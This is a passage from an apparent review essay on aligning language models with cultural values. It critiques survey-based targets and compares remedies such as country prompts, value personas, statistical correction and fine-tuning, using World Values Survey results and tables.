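At α = 2, the reply that everyone finds acceptable wins, even though only local people's ratings count. But somebody has to choose α, and a majority that wants its preferred reply to win will choose 0.

National averages also hide disagreement within a country. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of a second, equally large group choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still matches the national average of 50 per cent but is off by 60 points for each group. Describing the user in more detail may not solve this. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models answer 55 World Values Survey questions for 1,000 real respondents. Adding a profile with details such as age, education and continent raised the average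 correlation between GPT-5.1's answers and a person's own from 0.58 to 0.61. But for 81 per cent of people, the model's answers were closer to the group's typical answers than the person's own answers were. If another person from the same group had answered in the model's place, the figure would be about 50 per cent.

Zhong and colleagues call this stereotyping, but some of it is unavoidable. A model given only a few facts about someone will make the fewest errors by guessing the typical answer for people like them. When GPT-5.1 was given a conversation with the user instead of a profile, the figure fell to 32 per cent. The correlation also fell, to between 0.54 and 0.57, lower than with no information at all, so the model's answers became less stereotyped but no closer to the user's own.

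Yao and colleagues defend the use of cultural communities despite such problems, because people within a country agree substantially on many things. They treat information about a community as a starting assumption when a model has little information about the user. In their view, the model should revise this assumption as it gets more information, and the assumption should never override values the user has expressed.

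Survey answers may also not reflect careful thought. Someone can rate how justifiable divorce is in a few seconds without having thought about it before. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people with few opportunities may come to accept deprivation. A woman may say divorce is wrong partly because she grew up believing she could never leave a marriage. Asking what people would want if they were fully informed doesn't solve this, because an informed person can still want to harm themselves or others. Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* that crowdsourcing, human feedback and written constitutions all fail to provide enough justification or political legitimacy for a model's answers where reasonable people disagree.

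In the later paper *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel argues that models should follow principles that come out of fair processes, that developers can justify publicly, and that allow for differences in context. Such a process might include public discussion and voting. This approach still lets models fit local values, but it no longer uses surveys as the standard, since a country's residents might agree after discussion on principles that differ from their questionnaire answers.

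The remaining objection is that some rights are supposed to hold everywhere, whatever local people think. Gabriel accepts this limit on adapting to local values, and argues that technology may need built-in constraints against oppressive practices, even popular ones. He considers human rights a promising source of these constraints because people have justified them from African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions.

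However, rights leave many questions undecided. Gabriel points out that rights against interference have wide support but guide few decisions, while rights to goods such as education guide more decisions but have less support. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, adds that a general principle rarely determines how it should be applied, and cites findings that the stated principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial share of preference data. A right to physical safety clearly counts against telling the woman with the violent husband to stay, but it doesn't settle whether a couple who have merely grown apart should divorce. A model could reasonably give more weight to local expectations in the couple's case.

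OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) similarly combines universal limits with local adaptation. Its "red lines", such as those on persecution and mass surveillance, apply in every country. In products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, localisation can change language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. This restriction may not cover a version for a government's own use, such as the Emirati one.

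### What the targets mean for the three gaps

Whether a change in a model's answer is a fault depends on the target. A steerable model should change its answer if a user asks how a priest would see a divorce and then how a secular lawyer would, but not if the user only rewords the request. An Overton model should present the same range of views to everyone, but update that range as views gain or lose support, or it will keep presenting the values of one period. A distributional model should keep only the proportions of its answers stable. With the 50/30/20 split, someone who asks twice should get two different answers 62 per cent of the time.

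Each target can also leave people out. If an Overton model includes only views with at least 10 per cent support nationally, it drops a view that 5 per cent of the country holds, even if 40 per cent of one province holds it. A steerable model can express that province's views only if somebody asks it to and it has learned enough about them to avoid caricature. A distributional model expresses the view in one conversation out of 20, but not necessarily to the people who hold it.

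Each target also calls for a different explanation. Readers can see which views an Overton reply contains, but they need the developer to say who set the threshold and what it excluded. With a steerable model, they need to know whether it applies the requested values or only copies the conclusions usually associated with them. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of decisions in organisations, found that in one domain, models with about the same accuracy could differ widely in how closely they followed the intended decision process. A distributional model draws its answer at random, so chance determines whether a user is told that divorce is never justifiable or sometimes justifiable. If the model answers "never" and cites the sanctity of marriage, that may fairly explain why some people hold the view, but it doesn't explain why this user received that answer.

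## How well do the proposed remedies work?

Most proposed remedies aim to bring a model's survey answers closer to those of a country's people. The lightest remedies change only the prompt or adjust the answers afterwards, and the others retrain the model. A closer fit doesn't by itself make a model steadier, fairer to young people or easier to explain, so each remedy needs separate tests of these qualities.

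### Naming a country

Khan and colleagues found that naming a country steered older models erratically. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 101 World Values Survey questions in 13 pairings of language and country, such as Arabic for Jordan and English for Kenya. In one prompt they told the model "I am from Jordan", in another they told it to answer as if it were from Jordan, and in a third they asked how someone from Jordan would answer. In a fourth, they gave the question in the local language without naming a country.

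The table shows how much closer each prompt brought a model's answers to people's answers than the plain English question did. Distances run from 0 to 1, and a negative number means that the model's answers moved further from people's.

| Model | Distance with the plain English question | Local language only | User's country | Model plays a local | Model predicts a local's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
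| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.36 | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models. But a prediction mainly measures a model's knowledge of Jordanians, so it is more useful to a pollster than to a Jordanian who wants advice. When the user only mentioned their country, as happens in ordinary conversations, GPT-5.4's answers moved by 0.166 on average but got only 0.007 closer to people's answers.

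The distances could not have fallen to zero, because each model gave one answer per question and prompt. If a country splits 50/30/20 over three ordered answers, even the best single answer is 0.35 away from the population on this scale. Part of the remaining distance therefore comes from disagreement among people within a country. With only one answer per prompt, the study also can't show whether a model would give the same answer again.

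Predictions helped most for Jordan, Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia, and least for Britain, Canada and the United States, where they moved Qwen's answers further from people's. Religion was the easiest subject for all four models, while trust in institutions and questions about democracy remained hard. GPT-5.4 overestimated Indians' trust in institutions and failed to predict the high trust in China. Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that models can retrieve a coarse picture of a culture but struggle with finer distinctions. There is also more room for improvement in countries where people's answers are far from a model's usual ones, which may explain part of the pattern.

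Using a locally developed model did not guarantee a better result. Predicting how people in the three Arab countries would answer moved Jais-2-8B, a model built for Arabic, 0.022 further from their actual answers, while it moved the four general models 0.036 to 0.121 closer. Jais's size may be the reason, since it is much smaller than the leading commercial models.

### Describing a person's values

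*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* gives a model information about people's values, so it doesn't have to infer them from a country's name alone. The researchers turned each of real people's answers to the questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map into a short description. They gave the model one person's descriptions at a time, asked it other survey questions, and averaged its predictions over many people. They tested 12 models on the United Kingdom and nine countries from the edges of the map, including Ghana, Jordan and Japan.

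For most combinations of model and country, the model predicted average answers more accurately from the value descriptions than from a country's name or a list of demographic traits. The gains were largest for countries where the other prompts had produced poor predictions, such as Ghana. Adding the person's nationality made little difference, so the descriptions apparently already contained most of what the model could infer from it.

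The method needs survey data from a country to simulate it, so it can't help with countries that surveys miss. It also can't help a chatbot that has no information about the user's values. Some of the gain may come from the test's questions about religion, which are easier to answer when a person is described as devout.

Even with value personas, the predicted answers varied much less than people's. Raising the temperature adds variety, but it also pulls the average towards the middle of the scale. To prevent this, the researchers multiply by a second factor:

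new probability ∝ original probability^(1/T) × e^(β × answer),

where T is the temperature, "answer" is the option's number on the scale, and β takes whatever value keeps the average unchanged. The table shows the effect on a hypothetical question with three options.

| | First answer | Second | Third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prediction | 70% | 29% | 1% | 1.31 |
| T = 4 alone | 47% | 37% | 16% | 1.70 |
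| T = 4 with the average held | 73% | 23% | 4% | 1.31 |

The researchers set the temperature for each question using people's answers to the other questions, which brought the spread of the predictions much closer to the spread of people's answers. But the adjustment adds no information about who holds the less common views.

### Correcting the answers with survey data

Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, use survey data to correct a model's predictions directly. For example, a model might predict that 60 per cent of people trust doctors a lot when the true figure is 25 per cent. The researchers train a statistical program on many such pairs to convert the model's figures into more realistic ones, then apply it to new questions.

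The correction improved the fit in 95 per cent of the set-ups across 15 models and three surveys, by an average of about 16 points on a 0–100 scale, but it worsened the fit for some social groups. Describing a demographic group in the prompt added between 0 and 2.3 points on average for the five main models, which are now old.

Much of the gain may be unrelated to what any group thinks. When the prompt named no group, nine of the five main models' 15 corrected scores on the World Values Survey were exactly 80.3, though those nine had ranged from 46.5 to 75.3 before correction. The correction probably replaced the models' predictions with much the same shares each time, perhaps nearly equal ones. That would also help explain why Kambhatla and colleagues could fit it with as few as one to ten examples.

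### Training on whole distributions

First-token alignment, which the audit takes from *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, changes the model itself. The prompt asks how someone from a given country would answer a question and labels the options A, B, C and so on. The researchers treat the model's probabilities for these letters as its prediction of how answers in that country divide.

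Training then lowers the KL divergence of the human answers from this prediction. To save computing power, the researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. They trained seven models on 150 questions from 46 countries, then tested them on other questions and countries.

As a control, they also named a random wrong country in the test prompts. The table gives the average 1 − JSD for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

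| | Right country named | Wrong country named |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.613 | 0.599 |
| After training | 0.823 | 0.786 |

The trained model did much better with the wrong country than the untrained one did with the right country. Naming the right country instead of the wrong one raised the trained model's score by only 0.037, and by 0.015 to 0.032 for the other six models. The paper's text gives the average drop as 16.7 per cent, which doesn't match its table. For Llama, naming the right country raised the score by about 0.055 on questions from the training set and by 0.02 to 0.03 on new ones.

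Training therefore seems to have taught the models mostly how people anywhere tend to spread their answers. Before training, the base version of the same Llama model scored 0.765, far above the Instruct version, but after training the two scored nearly the same. Post-training had probably made the Instruct version too confident in single answers, and correcting that may account for much of the improvement.

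The control is a little strict, because people in different countries often give similar answers. Even a perfect model would predict almost as well if the prompt said Denmark instead of Sweden. But the researchers also found that the models' predictions varied less between countries than people's answers do, both before and after training, so the models miss some national differences.

Shuffling the answer options lowered the trained Llama model's score by 0.041 on average. The researchers consider this drop small compared with the gain from training, but it is as large as the benefit of naming the right country. They also caution that the trained models can only predict survey answers, and that their study doesn't show the training makes a general-purpose model less biased.

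### Training for one country

Survey options are a narrow kind of training material. *LKValues* (Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader set for Sri Lanka. The researchers surveyed 205 people online about 51 candidate values and kept the 40 that more than half endorsed. They used GPT-5-Mini to match news articles from 2009 to 2023 to these values and turn the articles into about 150,000 short situations, each with an explanation of how it supports a value. They then machine-translated the situations into Sinhala and trained three small open models on both languages.

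The models were tested on 1,000 questions about whether one, both or neither of two statements is justifiable. The two Qwen models became more accurate in Sinhala, gave fewer unusable answers and showed a smaller gap between Sinhala and English. The same method was less reliable for the third model, Aya-Expanse-8B.

It is hard to tell how much of this improvement concerns values, because the researchers also added 50,000 general Sinhala instructions to the training data. Those instructions may have taught the models to understand the questions better and answer in the right format. Comparing these models with one trained only on the general instructions would show how much the Sri Lankan values data contributed.

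The list of values is also uncertain. Even with a random sample of 205 people, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points at the 85 per cent confidence level the researchers use, so a value with 52 per cent support might not have a majority. An online survey can miss whole groups of people. Although people could take the survey in Tamil, the training data and the test are only in Sinhala and English. That is a serious omission from a set of "Sri Lankan" values, given that the country's long civil war involved Tamil separatists.

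### Training for the groups a model fits worst

In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) targeted their training at the groups a model matched worst. They defined 63 groups by country (China, Slovakia or the United States), sex, age and education, and asked three models to rate the importance of God from 1 to 10 as a member of each group would. The five groups that Bielik, a Polish model, matched worst were all American, and three of them were aged 18 to 29. The researchers trained Bielik on these groups' most common answers to 236 non-religious questions, then asked it about God again.

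| Groups | Average change in distance from people's answers |
|---|---|
| The five American groups in the training data | −16.8% |
| The 12 other American groups | +6.3% |
| The 23 Slovak groups | −10.4% |
| The 23 Chinese groups | +50.2% |

All three young American groups improved, by 14 to 19 per cent, but the five worst-fitting groups were now all Chinese and aged 50 or over. For Chinese men over 65 with little education, the distance more than tripled. An average over the 58 groups outside the training data shows no significant harm, because gains in one country offset losses in another.

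Czolgowski and Iyasele believe that Bielik learned something general about how these Americans answer surveys. Other Americans should then have benefited too, but only half of the 12 groups did. A second experiment also counts against this explanation. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model, on the answers of five mostly secular Chinese groups. The model then rated God as even more important than before, which worsened its fit for four of the five groups. Its fit for Americans improved by 13.5 per cent.

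Training pushed both models towards higher ratings, whether the answers came from Americans or Chinese people. The models may have learned to choose higher numbers generally. Training each model on the other country's answers would help to test this. The study used only one test question, in one wording, so even the gains for young Americans may not extend to other values.

### When a better score means less variety

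Fine-tuning can also make a model give nearly everyone the same answer. *Aligned but Flattened* trained six small open models on the answers of 20 people from each of 14 countries, then tested them on 80 others from each country. The prompts described each person's country, region, age, sex, education, class and marital status. Training brought the models' answers 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100 closer to the real people's, but the answers varied much less. In the table, the diversity score is the average difference between answers given for people from different countries.

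| | Models before training | Models after training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity score | 17.5–31.2 | 0.5–10.6 | 37.9 |
| How often they give the most common human answer | 39–42% | 46–58% | 50% |
| Number of different options chosen per question | 2.1–2.7 | 1.1–1.7 | 3.6 |

54 per cent of people said they trust people of another nationality "somewhat", but nearly all the trained models gave the answer "do not trust very much", whichever person they were simulating. That answer was in the middle of the range, so it was never far from anyone's.

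Scoring models by how often they match each person's answer favours models that never express the minority view. Suppose 60 per cent of similar people choose one answer and 40 per cent another. A model that always gives the majority answer is right 60 per cent of the time, while a model that gives both answers in the correct proportions, but can't tell which person holds which view, is right only 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A developer who chooses the model with the best score will therefore choose the first model.

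The researchers also set the temperature to zero, which would hide any minority view the models had learned. This can't fully explain why the trained models' answers varied less, because the untrained models were tested under the same conditions. But the untrained models' extra variation wasn't necessarily accurate, since the fit improved when it disappeared. Checking the probability of each option would show whether the trained models still give the minority view some weight.

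First-token training suggests that fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. Its loss penalises a model for leaving out an answer that people choose. The training made the base Llama model's predictions slightly more varied between countries, but made the Instruct version's less varied.

*Aligned but Flattened* suggests that a deeper cause may be that fine-tuning squeezes cultural information into a small part of the network. In most cases, less than 10 per cent of the units most active before fine-tuning were still among the most active afterwards. This comparison shows that the model changed, but not that the change made its answers uniform, and the paper doesn't claim to prove a cause.

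They also warn that minorities lose most, and report that the fit for one poorly matched Nigerian group fell in every family of models. But in their table, the fit fell in all six models only when they left American and Australian answers out of the training data. When they trained on answers from all 14 countries, the fit fell clearly for two models, hardly changed for one and rose for three.

### How answers go together

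A model can match the overall answers to every question and still misrepresent which views people hold together. Suppose half of a country's people consider religion important and half consider divorce wrong. The table shows how the two views combine among these people and in a model's simulated population.

| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Religion important, divorce wrong | 40% | 25% |
| Religion important, divorce acceptable | 10% | 25% |
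| Religion unimportant, divorce wrong | 10% | 25% |
| Religion unimportant, divorce acceptable | 40% | 25% |

On each question taken alone, the model's answers split 50/50, as people's do, so its 1 − JSD would be a perfect 1. But the correlation between the two answers is 0.6 among people and zero in the model. Four in five religious people in this country think divorce is wrong, compared with half of the model's religious respondents.

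First-token training and the statistical correction can't reproduce such links between answers by themselves, because they predict the answers to each question separately and don't model individual people. A model that gives everyone the same answer can't reproduce them either, since its answers don't vary. Value personas might do better because each starts from one real person's combination of values, but the researchers scored the average and spread of answers to each question, not the correlations between questions.

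One test is to tell the model how a person answered one question, ask it to predict their answer to the next, and compare its predictions with the actual answers of people who gave the same first answer. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* proposes a correlation measure that would also expose the problem. But a country's correlations are harder to measure than its averages because they require individual answers from enough respondents, which published national percentages don't include.

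### What the studies tested besides fit

None of these studies repeated its tests after a model update or followed a model through a long conversation, so their evidence on stability mostly concerns wording and format.

| Remedy | Stability | Age groups | Explanation of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country prompts | One answer per prompt | Not compared | Compares ways of naming a country |
| Value personas | Varies the instructions and descriptions | Results by country | Compares values with demographic traits |
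| Statistical correction | Makes scores vary less between set-ups | Mixed results across social groups | Not separated from a general flattening of the predictions |
| First-token training | Shuffling the options costs 0.041 | Results by country | Wrong-country control |
| Training on Sri Lankan values | Varies the framing of prompts | Results by language and type of value | Not separated from better Sinhala |
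| Training for the worst-fitting groups | One wording | Young Americans improve, older Chinese people lose | Breakdown by country, which doesn't support cultural learning |
| Training on individuals' answers | Three wordings per question | Age in the prompts, results by country | Compares active units without testing cause |

The wrong-country control gave the clearest evidence of what a remedy had changed, and it would be easy to use elsewhere. For example, researchers could predict Ghanaians' answers using the value personas of Japanese respondents and measure how much worse the fit is. MARK, the audit's own remedy for interpretability, did poorly on a similar check, because its accuracy was about the same with random personality types.

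The remedies in the table also train the model on survey answers or value labels, or don't train it at all. Developers could instead train on the Community Alignment dataset, which records people's choices between replies. Part of the dataset is balanced by age, so they could use it to check whether training on younger raters' choices brings a model's ordinary replies closer to what other young people prefer.
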